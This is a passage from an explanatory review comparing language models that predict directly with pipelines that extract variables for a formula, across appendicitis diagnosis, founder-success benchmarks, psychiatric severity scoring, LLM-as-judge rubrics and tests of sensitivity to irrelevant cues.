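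However, the trees had learned from 580 children with known diagnoses, while the direct models were given no diagnosed cases. The paper doesn't test a version of Llama that learned from the same children, or a formula that worked without them. The result could therefore be due to the trees' access to known diagnoses, though not to a difference in source material.

Length of stay is a further problem because it is a likely source of hindsight leakage. Nobody knows it when a child arrives with stomach pain, and a child who has an operation usually stays longer than one who goes home with a mild infection. The template was meant to include every available variable, so the direct models were probably given it too, but only the trees could learn from past cases how closely it tracked the diagnosis. Retraining the trees without it would show how much of the 0.851 depends on it.

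The paper also reports results for the same kind of trees working from the original tables, which give a rough estimate of the accuracy lost in extraction. With the tables, the trees had an accuracy of 0.895, with one missed case and 20 false alarms. With Llama's extracted variables, the accuracy was 0.851. The two tests differ slightly in size (200 and 202 children), but the loss is about four percentage points, mostly from extra false alarms. It would probably be larger with notes written by doctors.

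ClaMPAPP ranked the Regensburg children very well, with an AUC of 0.982, but its predicted risks were far too high. The researchers fitted a correction with the same form as the rescaling formula described earlier, with k about 0.05 and b about 1.1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into about 5%. Training a formula on outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee calibration, even at the hospital that supplied the training data.

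### The second hospital

In Düsseldorf, 230 of the 301 children (76%) had appendicitis, compared with 43% in the Regensburg test. Accuracy is misleading when appendicitis is this common, so for comparison the table includes a rule that calls every child positive.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Missed cases (of 230) | False alarms (of 71) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 0.807 | 0.881 | 15 | 43 | 0.66 |
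| Call every child positive | 0.764 | 0.866 | 0 | 71 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 0.724 | 0.797 | 67 | 16 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 | 0.776 | 78 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.708 | 0.797 | 57 | 31 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 76 | 13 | 0.74 |

ClaMPAPP had the highest accuracy and F1 of any model the paper tested, which the paper presents as evidence that the system works in a new place. But calling every child positive also beats all the direct models in this table on both measures. ClaMPAPP flagged 258 of the 301 children as positive, and its specificity was only 0.394. Its balanced accuracy was ten percentage points below GPT-5.5's and about level with that of Llama, the model it uses as its extractor, when Llama predicted directly.

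Balanced accuracy gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. A hospital may reasonably weight them differently, because a missed appendicitis can rupture, while a false alarm may lead only to more tests. ClaMPAPP missed 63 fewer cases than GPT-5.5 but raised 33 more false alarms, so it does better if a missed case is at least about half as bad as a false alarm, which most doctors would accept.

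Compared with calling every child positive, ClaMPAPP avoided 28 false alarms but missed 15 cases. It does better than that rule only if a missed case is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm (28/15 = 1.9). A hospital that considers missed cases worse than that would do better to investigate every child. In Regensburg, by the same calculation, ClaMPAPP does better until a missed case is 44 times as bad as a false alarm.

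ClaMPAPP still ranked the children in Düsseldorf fairly well, with an AUC of 0.804, so a higher cut-off might have helped. It would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases. The direct models gave only yes-or-no answers, so it is unknown how well they could rank the children. Their results also changed considerably when the two halves of each note were swapped.

The source of ClaMPAPP's Düsseldorf figures is also uncertain. Before choosing a formula, the researchers compared several on the original tables, including LightGBM and XGBoost, the boosted-tree program that ClaMPAPP uses.

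| Düsseldorf results | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP, from notes | 215 | 15 | 43 | 28 |
| LightGBM, from tables | 215 | 15 | 43 | 28 |
| XGBoost, from tables | 211 | 19 | 38 | 33 |

ClaMPAPP's row matches LightGBM's in every count and differs from XGBoost's. Extraction errors could have shifted XGBoost's results to exactly these numbers, but that would be quite a coincidence, and a copying mistake is a simpler explanation. If so, the figures are for a formula working from a table, with no language model involved, and the paper has no usable result for the complete system at a second hospital. The XGBoost row wouldn't support the claim either, since its balanced accuracy of 0.69 is still below GPT-5.5's.

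### Predicting which founders succeed

Investors deciding which founders to back face a similar prediction problem, but with much rarer positive cases. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests such predictions with 9,000 anonymised profiles of mostly American founders. A founder counts as successful if their company later sold or listed on the stock market for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. In the benchmark, 9% of founders succeed, compared with about 1.9% in reality.

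VCBench ranks methods by F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight because each wrong pick costs an investor money:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The earlier pneumonia example, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, has an F0.5 of 0.625. Calling every founder a success gives a precision of 9% and a recall of 100%, for an F0.5 of 0.11.

In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) reports that formulas did much better than direct prediction on this benchmark. An unnamed language model that read the profiles and predicted directly scored 0.127. A single rule, which predicts success for anyone who has already sold a company or taken one public, scored 0.289. Boosted trees using that rule and 28 variables, such as university rank and the size of previous employers, scored 0.303.

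The direct score is hardly better than calling every founder a success, and other language models did much better. Chen and colleagues tested nine models, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.251. GPT-5 scored only 0.162 because it found just 4% of all the successes, although more than half of the founders it chose succeeded, the second-highest precision of the nine. Nobody had adjusted GPT-5's cut-off to suit F0.5, whereas Ihlamur tuned the trees' cut-off for that score.

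The score for the single rule is also misleading. It comes from 900 validation founders, of whom 81 succeeded. The rule found 13 of those 81, and to score 0.289 it must have flagged 36 founders in all. Ihlamur also reports that the rule flagged 106 of the 3,600 training founders, 26 of them correctly.

| Founders | Successes | Flagged by the rule | Of these, succeeded | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
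| Training set (3,600) | 324 | 106 | 26 | 0.17 |
| Validation set (900) | 81 | 36 | 13 | 0.29 |
| Both together (4,500) | 405 | 142 | 39 | 0.20 |

The rule did well on the validation set by luck. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rule on all 4,500 founders and reported percentages that give the same totals of 142 and 39. The rule's F0.5 on all the founders is about 0.20, below GPT-4o's.

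The boosted trees had a fairer test on another 4,500 founders, whose outcomes the organisers had kept private. They scored 0.281, flagging 224 founders, of whom 73 succeeded. At its average precision and recall, GPT-4o would flag about 225 founders in a group of that size, and about 66 would succeed. The trees therefore found about seven more successful founders than a good direct model would, but they had learned from thousands of VCBench outcomes, while GPT-4o had learned from none.

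### What a language model can add to the variables

Ihlamur also tested extraction itself by having Claude Haiku, a small language model, read each profile and fill in nine variables, such as depth of expertise and signs of conviction. The trees' cross-validated score rose from 0.254 to 0.261 when two-thirds of the profiles were complete, but fell to 0.253 when all of them were. The new variables still accounted for 26% of the trees' total importance, because the trees used them in place of existing variables that carried the same information.

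The result arose because the profile text in VCBench contained no additional information. Chen and colleagues generated it from the same structured fields that Ihlamur used for the 28 variables. As Ihlamur acknowledges, the finding therefore provides little evidence about founders' own biographies or pitch documents. The 0.281 also comes from a formula applied to database fields, so it does not reflect the errors that extraction would introduce.

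Kumar, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction*, found the opposite in another set of founder profiles. Their formulas used variables that a language model had derived, including a grade from 0 to 4 for how well a founder's skills suited the business. In a test group where 7.9% of founders succeeded, about 82% of the founders the formulas picked succeeded, or 10.4 times the group's rate. Without the variables that depended on a language model, the success rate of the picks fell to about 36%, or 4.6 times the group's rate.

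However, the same system predicted how much money each company would raise with an average error of less than 4%. Nobody can forecast a young company's funding that closely from its founder's background. More likely, some of the variables contained information from after the investment decision (hindsight leakage), or the language model recognised successful companies and gave their founders inflated grades (concept leakage). Kumar and colleagues did not test direct prediction, so the study doesn't show which design is more accurate.

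A language model may recognise successful founders from their profiles, because many of them are famous. Chen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to identify 300 successful founders. It named 17% of them from the original records with the names removed, but only 1.3% from the final anonymised profiles. GPT-4o's F0.5 was 0.364 on the original records and 0.251 on the anonymised ones. The original records also contained more detail, but Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains most of the difference. Because VCBench uses the anonymised profiles, its results probably owe little to models remembering the answers.

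### Teaching the language model from outcomes

Several other teams have tried formulas on VCBench. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) fits a random forest to 42 variables from the structured fields. Mahesh and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write code for screening rules, such as "attended a top-50 university and has sold a company", and fitted a logistic regression to the results. In *Rule Forest*, Griffin, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write yes-or-no questions and answer them for each founder, then predicted success for founders with enough yes answers. Theirs is the only one of these methods that extracts its variables from the text.

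Two more methods keep direct prediction but let the language model learn from known outcomes. *Policy Induction* (Mu, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) puts a written investment policy in the model's prompt and has the model revise it repeatedly, using feedback based on founders whose outcomes are known. Verifiable-RL, from the investment research group Vela Research, trains the model itself by rewarding correct predictions.

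| Method | What makes the prediction | Learned from outcomes? | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable-RL | Language model | Yes | 0.366 |
| Policy Induction | Language model | Yes | 0.340 |
| Boosted trees, private test | Formula | Yes | 0.281 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Formula | Yes | 0.281 |
| Rules as code, first round | Formula | Yes | 0.277 |
| GPT-4o | Language model | No | 0.251 |
| Rules as code, second round | Formula | Yes | 0.250 |
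| Random forest | Formula | Yes | 0.246 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | No | 0.162 |

These scores come from different parts of the dataset, so differences of two or three hundredths mean little. Some are also too favourable, because Mahesh and colleagues chose their rules using all 4,500 labelled founders, including those they later tested on. Even so, their second round of more specialised rules scored lower than the first.

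The two highest scores belong to language models that predict directly after learning from outcomes. One of them, Verifiable-RL, still ranked first when Qu (2026) checked the rankings for *From Ideas to Actions*, dated September 2026. The formulas score higher than most language models that haven't learned from outcomes, but they lose this advantage when the language model learns from outcomes too. On this benchmark, learning from past founders seems to matter more than whether a formula or a language model makes the final prediction.

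Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the combining step in *LLM-AR*. They had DeepSeek-V3 study founders with known outcomes and write if-then rules, each with a probability. A logic program then calculated each new founder's chances from the rules. In a variation, GPT-4o mini made the prediction from the same rules. They scored the results by F0.25, which gives precision even more weight than F0.5 does.

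| What makes the prediction | Precision | Recall | F0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, without the rules | 49.5% | 8.0% | 0.378 |
| GPT-4o mini, with the rules | 46.2% | 12.0% | 0.395 |
| Logic program, with the rules | 59.5% | 8.7% | 0.416 |

The logic program beat unaided GPT-4o mini by 0.038. Giving the model the learned rules narrowed the gap to 0.021. That gap may remain because the program combines its inputs better, but the researchers also tuned the program's cut-offs on a separate group of founders and did not do so for the model. The program's score ranged from 0.29 to 0.48 across the 12 test splits, so a difference of 0.021 is weak evidence for either explanation.

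Qu reports a much larger gap on a different task, predicting from a business proposal whether a company will succeed. A language model checked the size of the market and the company's defences against competitors, and a fixed rule averaged the two verdicts. This scored an F0.5 of 0.630 on 396 companies, compared with 0.273 for a language model alone. But the system also searched public sources for market evidence, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the rule. The proposals could also include text from companies' current websites. Qu removed obvious clues to the outcome, but a company that still has a website is more likely to have survived.

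### What ClinStructor measures

*ClinStructor* provides clearer evidence on one part of the question, because both of its methods learned from the same 7,078 hospital patients. Giving small language models 50 extracted answers instead of full admission notes lowered their best AUC for predicting deaths by 0.01 to 0.03.

To choose the questions, the researchers showed the extractor 1,000 notes, half of them from patients who had died. For each note, it proposed 20 questions and rated their importance from 0 to 1. A program grouped the questions that had the same wording or the same short name, added up the ratings in each group and kept the 50 with the highest totals. The extractor then answered those questions for every patient. It answered "N/A" when the note lacked the information or the question didn't apply, which was the case for about 40% of the answers with Llama as the extractor and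 about half with Qwen.

All eight small models that made the predictions had a higher AUC with the full notes, by 0.013 to 0.043. The gap was largest for the two smallest models. Most of the useful information came from a few questions. For one Llama model, ten questions gave an AUC of 0.849 and all 50 gave 0.854. A Qwen model needed 20 questions to reach 0.849 and got 0.869 with all 50.

These losses probably understate what a builder would lose with a regression, because *ClinStructor* measures the accuracy lost by condensing a note, not the full loss from turning it into variables for a formula. Many of the questions are very broad, such as "what is the patient's medical history?", and the answers are text that another language model has to interpret. The researchers expect that restricting the answers to numbers or categories would require more questions and might reduce accuracy.

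The loss of accuracy could also be smaller than it appears. Earlier researchers made the admission notes from discharge summaries by keeping only the sections with information available at admission. If those sections still contained hints about the outcome, the models given the full text could have used them, while the 50 questions might have left them out. Some of the lost AUC would then have depended on information that hospitals don't have when a patient arrives.

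### Text written by people

ClaMPAPP and VCBench both used text that a program had generated from tables. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) instead used notes that doctors in Paris had written during 2,254 hospital stays for heart failure. The task was to predict which patients would die within three months of leaving hospital, and about 11% did. The formula was a logistic regression on 41 variables from the hospital's database. Three small language models predicted directly from the notes, from the database variables or from both.

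| Method | Source | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Database variables | 0.38 |
| Best text-trained model | Notes | 0.40 |
| Best trained combination | Both | 0.48 |
| Best direct prediction | Notes | 0.26 |
| Best direct prediction | Database variables | 0.20 |
| Predict death for everyone | Neither | 0.20 |

With the database variables, the language models did no better than predicting death for everyone, and some predicted it for nearly everyone. They did somewhat better with the doctors' notes. But a model trained on those notes did as well as the regression, and combining notes and variables did better than either alone. The notes therefore contained useful information that was not in the 41 variables, although the models without this training made little use of it.

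The results hold for real notes, with their abbreviations and gaps, but the other objections remain. Unlike the directly prompted models, the regression learned from known outcomes. The prompted models had 4 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading systems, and gave yes-or-no answers with no adjustable cut-off. The 41 variables also came straight from the database, so the regression's inputs contained no extraction errors.

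Griffin and colleagues used a language model to extract variables from human-written text. They took 5,000 loan requests from Kiva, a website where lenders jointly fund small loans, and predicted which would fail to attract enough money. Of these requests, 4.4% failed. A language model wrote yes-or-no questions about the requests and answered them for each one. Griffin and colleagues then compared a simple count of the yeses with a regression that gave each question its own weight.

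The simple count did about as well as the regression, as it did with the founders. Griffin and colleagues used a set of founders with a realistic success rate of 1.9%, or about one in 50. About one in ten of the founders selected by the count succeeded, and adding a few questions from an expert raised this to about one in six. Griffin and colleagues conclude that a language model is more useful for producing readable variables than for making the prediction.

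Griffin and colleagues' count of yes answers gives every question the same weight, but it still depends heavily on known outcomes. To predict founders' success, they showed the language model successful and unsuccessful examples before it wrote the questions. They then used further outcomes to discard weak questions, rank the rest, and decide how many to keep and how many yes answers to require. The models that predicted founders' success directly were given at most four labelled examples. Choosing questions by past outcomes can therefore give a formula most of its advantage, even when nobody fits any weights.

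## Accuracy when a fixed rule adds up the parts

Many builders have no past outcomes for fitting weights or choosing questions. They can still have a language model score each part of a case separately, then combine the scores using a rule chosen in advance.

*HiMA-MDD* (2026) describes a system of this kind for detecting depression in recorded interviews. It scores eight symptoms, including low mood, poor sleep and fatigue, from 0 to 3 each. The symptoms and the scale come from the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire that patients normally fill in themselves. A program adds up the eight scores and flags anyone with a total of 10 or more out of 24.

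Like a fitted formula, the sum treats every case the same way. Two patients with the same eight scores always get the same total, and a reviewer can check the addition by hand. But the sum has no weights learned from outcomes, so it counts poor appetite in full even if the model often misreads it or the other symptoms already provide the same information. Nobody has adjusted the cut-off to the model either, so a model that scores everyone slightly low will miss people whose true total is just above 10.

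A formula can still predict well without fitted weights, since Dawes's equal-weight sums beat human judges. Comparing a language model's own total with a fixed sum is also a fairer test of how well the model combines information than comparing it with a fitted formula, because neither total is fitted to outcomes.

### PTSD severity from spoken accounts

Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, made this comparison for post-traumatic stress disorder. The participants were 1,437 responders to the attack on the World Trade Center. They spoke for an average of seven and a half minutes in answer to on-screen questions about their lives and the effects of the attack. They also filled in a 17-item symptom questionnaire, and the models estimated the total score from transcripts of the spoken answers.

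The questionnaire has four subscales: re-experiencing the event, avoidance, dysphoria (low mood and related symptoms) and hyperarousal (being constantly on edge). Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, estimated the total in two ways. In one, it scored each subscale and a program combined the scores; in the other, it gave the total directly. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with people's own questionnaire totals.

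| Extra information in the prompt | Four subscales combined | Total predicted directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.407 | 0.443 |
| Definitions of the subscales | 0.426 | 0.463 |
| The interview questions | 0.417 | 0.412 |
| Background on the study | 0.402 | 0.470 |
| The usual distribution of scores | 0.407 | 0.452 |
| Best result for each method, with three solved examples and rescaling | 0.455 | 0.482 |

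After the estimates were rescaled to match the known average and spread of the real scores, direct prediction did better than combining subscales in 14 of the 16 combinations of information and examples that Kaliosis and colleagues tried. All 16 used the same people and the same model, so they are not independent confirmations, and most of the differences are small. Without extra information, the average error was 13.9 points for the combined subscales and 11.0 for the direct total, but rescaling reduced these to 8.5 and 8.4.

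The result is still a problem for the fixed rule because the rule was correct by definition. The questionnaire total is the sum of its subscales, so a model that scored every subscale correctly would also have got the total right.

Two graduate students in clinical psychology also estimated severity from 187 of the transcripts, after practising on 70 interviews and seeing the true score after each one. Their estimates correlated at 0.44 with the questionnaire totals, compared with 0.53 for Llama and 0.59 for GPT-5. The students agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.96, where 1 is perfect), helped by discussions after every 50 transcripts, but they still missed much of what people reported about themselves. This comparison favours the models only if the questionnaire measures severity accurately. Someone who plays down their symptoms on a form may reveal them to a trained reader, whose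 higher estimate would then count as an error.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Kaliosis and colleagues suggest that scoring the subscales separately adds noise, which accumulates in the total. Llama's subscale scores correlated with one another at 0.53 on average, compared with 0.71 for people's own subscale scores.

Adding up noisy scores can also make a total more accurate, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a model scores n symptoms and is right on average, with a typical error (standard deviation) of s on each. If the errors on any two symptoms have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the total is

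s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With eight symptoms and a typical error of one point on each, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.8 points |
| 1/7 | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 6.0 points |
| 1 (the same error every time) | 8.0 points |

If the model's typical error is four points when it predicts the total directly, the sum is more accurate only when the correlation between errors is below 1/7. That is hard to achieve when one model scores every symptom, because a model that mistakes a flat voice or gloomy phrasing for depression is likely to score low mood, fatigue and poor concentration all too high.

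The low correlation between Llama's subscale scores suggests that its errors were at least partly independent, which should have made the sum more accurate. With four subscales and fully independent errors, the sum is less accurate than the direct total only if the typical error on each subscale is more than half the typical error of the direct total. Since each subscale covers only part of the total, Llama would have to be much less accurate on the subscales, relative to their size, than on the total. This is plausible, because a short recording can show how badly someone is doing without covering every group of symptoms.

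Adding up scores doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a model estimated 24 psychiatric symptom scores from interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia. In open interviews, five scores missed the study's standard of accuracy, and the model underestimated all five. In another type of interview, called PSYCHS, three scores missed the standard. The model underestimated anxiety and depression but overestimated disorganised thinking, so these errors would partly cancel in a total.

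Leaving a symptom out of the text can cause the same bias. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compares several instructions for scoring the PHQ-8 from an interview, including one to score "Not at all" for any symptom that did not come up. Suppose a patient's true scores add up to 11, including 2 for poor sleep and 1 for appetite, and the interviewer never asks about either. A model that follows the instruction perfectly will give a total of 8, below the cut-off of 10. A model predicting the total directly can allow for what the interviewer left out, though nobody can see by how much. The study's main finding, given in its title, is also a problem for a sum, because a rater's habit of scoring high or low affects all eight symptoms and adding them up does not cancel it.

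### Parts that leave something out

A sum also needs a complete list of parts. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows what happens when the list is incomplete. The task is to label an answer as supported, partly supported or unsupported by comparing it with a reference answer. A correct answer that omits some of the reference counts as partly supported.

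In whole-answer judging, the model considers correctness, completeness and unsupported details together and gives a label. In claim-by-claim judging, it breaks the answer into separate claims, checks each against the reference and then gives a label. Zhang also tested a version that breaks up the reference instead and checks whether the answer covers each piece. Every method used one request per answer. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

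| Dataset | Whole answer | Answer split into claims | Reference split into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (questions with several correct readings) | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) | 99.8% | 92.8% | 99.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.3% |

Across four models, whole-answer judging was more accurate than claim-by-claim judging by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points on ASQA and by 1.75 to 7 points on QAMPARI. On TruthfulQA, claim-by-claim judging was more accurate by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the models.

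Nearly all of the gap on ASQA came from incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of these when it checked the answer claim by claim, because each claim was true and the missing facts were not among them. When it split the reference into claims instead, the missing facts were included and it recognised 87%. Splitting the reference used 28% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, than judging the whole answer. Checking the answer claim by claim can still find misconceptions, because the false statement is in the answer.

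The main claim-by-claim instructions, unlike those for whole-answer judging, did not mention completeness, which could have explained the gap. Zhang therefore tried claim-by-claim instructions that asked for completeness. With these, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78% on a sample of 50 answers, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of whole-answer judging.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a correct label. Zhang made the incomplete ASQA answers by keeping half of the reference. When labelling 60 answers from the three datasets by hand, Zhang judged nine of these shortened answers to be fully supported. Against the hand labels, claim-by-claim judging was slightly more accurate for every model, with 54 or 55 correct labels compared with 52 or 53.

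The model chose the final label itself in all of these tests, so the tests do not measure how well a fixed rule combines the claims. But a rule that counted supported claims would have the same gap, because it would not count omitted facts.

### Parts that barely differ

Separate scores are also of little use if they all measure the same thing. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, studied 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. Trained raters had scored each essay overall and on ten qualities, such as complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. Bannò and colleagues combined the scores of the 12 most consistent raters, adjusting for how strict each rater was.

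They then asked three models for either a score on one quality or an overall score, and compared each with the raters' combined score for that quality. Each cell of the table gives the correlation for the single-quality score first, then the correlation for the overall score.

| Who scored the essays | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.91 |
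| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
| One human rater | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score tracked all three qualities better than its specific scores did. Qwen and Llama tracked complexity and logicality slightly better when asked for specific scores, but tracked willingness much worse. The human raters' overall scores also tracked each quality better than their specific scores did.

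This could happen because the raters' scores for the separate qualities hardly differed. Their overall score correlated at 0.976 or higher with each of these three. Good writers tend to do well on every quality. The raters also gave the overall score first, so it may have influenced their other scores through a halo effect. Bannò and colleagues did not test a sum of the ten qualities. A sum could have evened out some random error, but it would have added little new information.

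The specific scores still had some use. Bannò and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify the qualities in which an essay was weak compared with its own average. GPT-4.1 had an average F0.5 of 0.34 on this task, compared with 0.31 for a single human rater and 0.12 for guessing. Someone advising a student needs to know how the essay's qualities differ, even if those differences barely affect the overall ranking.

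Asking about each property in a separate request is a common way to keep a model's answers independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether it also makes the answers more accurate. Three fast, low-priced models judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts from nine datasets with human labels. Each request contained either one criterion or the full list of criteria (the rubric), and the models gave a separate verdict on every criterion in both cases.

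Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed the two methods to be within five percentage points of each other, seven were inconclusive, and four showed clear differences. Using the whole rubric in one request was better by about six points for two of the models on essays by English learners. It was worse by 5.3 points for one model on long answers to questions, and by 4.5 points for another on chatbot replies. Using separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, although it took nearly five times as many requests.

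The learners' essays also show how a consistent error builds up when scores are added. With separate requests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored the essays an average of 1.28 levels below the human raters on each of six traits. Part of that gap arises because the study rounded half-way human scores up, but without the rounding, the sum of the six traits would still be about six levels too low. The other two models also scored the essays too low, by 0.77 and 1.16 levels, so averaging the three models' scores would not have removed the error.

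### Studies in which splitting helped

Several teams have found that judging the parts improves the final judgement. They were generally testing their own methods, and most changed more than one thing at a time.

*SCAN* (2025) introduces a method for evaluating language models' answers. When DeepSeek-R1 judged each answer as a whole, its accuracy was 56.9%. Splitting the judgement into separate measures of quality raised this to 61.3%. The full method, which also used comparisons between answers from different models and showed the judge baseline answers, reached 69.6%, so splitting alone accounts for about a third of the improvement.

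*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), by the developers of a company's in-house model, reports larger gains. They had DeepSeek-V3 choose the better of two answers and measured its agreement with experts by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For summaries, showing the judge a checklist raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.68. For written content, having it grade every criterion before choosing raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.79. In both cases the model still made the final choice, so these results support using a checklist but not replacing the model's judgement with a sum.

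*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) splits legal answers into small points before judging them. The paper claims that the method's scores are closer to those of lawyers, who rated each answer's correctness and relevance from 1 to 5.

Agreement with experts matters here because models can agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model split scoring guides into small criteria and reworded those on which five model judges disagreed. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. Small criteria also do not always make models agree more. When the 19 models in *JudgeProfile* (2026) judged each item once, pairs of models agreed on 76.7% of overall preferences and 76.5% of judgements about 87 separate attributes. Agreement was higher, at 81.0%, only for 20 attributes that the researchers had selected partly because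 individual models judged them consistently.

The closest test of a fixed sum is *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025), from the University of New Hampshire. Models graded each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3 on exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, with a separate request for each grade. A fixed rule then added the four grades and converted the total into a relevance label, so that 10 to 12 points meant "perfectly relevant", for example. In another version, the model received the four grades along with the passage and chose the label itself. Human labels had helped to set the cut-offs for the sum, so the rule depended partly on past answers.

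Farzi and Dietz used the labels to rank search systems and compared the rankings with those based on human labels. On the main dataset, with a small Llama model, the rank correlation was 0.990 when the grades were summed, 0.994 when the model combined them, and between 0.975 and 0.989 for three methods that asked the model for the label directly. They treat differences of up to 0.005 as ties, so the sum tied with the best direct method. Across three models and three datasets, the correlations for the sum and the model's combination never differed by more than 0.011. The model's combination scored slightly higher in six of the nine tests, and the sum did in two.

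Despite these high correlations, many individual passages were mislabeled. When the small Llama model combined the grades, only 39% of its labels matched the human ones exactly. Of the labels that were wrong by at least two levels, 92% were too high. This had little effect on the ranking of the search systems because it raised all their scores similarly. The same bias would not cancel out for a clinic that compares one patient's total with a fixed cut-off.

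## Testing whether irrelevant details change the prediction

The pneumonia note from the emergency department mentions that the patient is a "retired concert pianist". If deleting those three words changes her predicted risk of death, something is wrong with the prediction, however accurate the method is on average. The same applies to other irrelevant details, such as typing errors, sentence order or a famous name.

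### Running the test

The tester takes a set of files, changes one irrelevant cue in each without changing the facts, and runs both versions through each design. The main result is the number of cases whose prediction changed. An average can hide these changes. If typing errors move 40 of 1,000 patients above the cut-off and 40 others below it, the share of high-risk patients stays the same although 80 predictions have changed.

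The count needs a baseline because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), which used three sets of questions, adding a short cue, usually a single sentence, shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Repeated runs without a cue differed by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

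An added sentence also makes the prompt longer, which might change the answer regardless of the sentence's content. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) therefore compares each emotional story with a neutral passage of nearly the same length. It also changes a fact that should change the answer. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the lender requires 680. The applicant should still be refused if the prompt adds a story of hardship, but approved if the score is raised to 700.

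| Version of the file | Correct result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, run again | Same prediction | Random variation between runs |
| Irrelevant cue added | No more changes than in the rerun | Sensitivity to the cue or to length |
| Neutral text of equal length added | No more changes than in the rerun | Sensitivity to length |
| Relevant fact changed | Different prediction | The method overlooks or underweights the fact |

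Without the last row, a method that predicts a 20% risk for everybody would pass perfectly.

### How variables restrict a cue's route

In direct prediction, the model receives the cue with the rest of the note, so the cue can influence the answer in any way. In extraction plus formula, the formula receives only the extracted variables, so a cue can change the predicted risk only by changing their values. A tester can find any changed values by comparing the variables extracted from two versions of the note that differ only in the cue.

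In the earlier example of an extractor that makes mistakes, the refitted formula gave a risk of 33.2% to cases recorded as having the trait and 12.6% to the others. Suppose adding typing errors makes the extractor wrongly switch the trait from "absent" to "present" in 3% of cases, or 30 in 1,000. Each of those 30 risks rises by 20.6 percentage points, so the average predicted risk rises by 0.03 × 20.6 ≈ 0.6 points. The tester can list the 30 cases and reread their notes to see what caused the errors.

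With direct prediction, the average risk might also move by 0.6 points, and the tester could again list the cases that changed. But the list would not show whether the model had misread a fact or weighed the same facts differently. There would also be no known limit on how far the predicted risk for one case could move, whereas with this formula it can't move by more than 20.6 points.

The protection is weaker when a formula has many variables, because one cue may change several of them through a halo effect. The formula gives no protection if the cue is itself a variable. In the error-driven search described earlier, the most influential variable was the spelling and capitalization of a Stack Overflow title, so typing errors would directly affect that formula's prediction.

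### Swapping the halves of a note

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, the paper on the appendicitis system ClaMPAPP, tests both designs on the same altered text. The researchers split each child's templated record in two, swapped the halves, and had Llama 3.1 rewrite the result as a natural note.

The paper doesn't report how many children's predictions changed, but its totals for each version of the notes imply a minimum. In Düsseldorf, for example, GPT-5.5 found 152 of the children with appendicitis before the swap and 189 after it, so at least 37 of those predictions changed. Its false alarms rose from 10 to 20, so at least 10 predictions also changed among the children without appendicitis, making at least 47 in total.

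| Method | Regensburg accuracy | Predictions changed, of 202 | Düsseldorf accuracy | Predictions changed, of 301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 0.851 → 0.807 | at least 13 | 0.807 → 0.764 | at least 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.748 → 0.624 | at least 25 | 0.708 → 0.797 | at least 47 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 0.752 → 0.515 | at least 48 | 0.724 → 0.794 | at least 41 |
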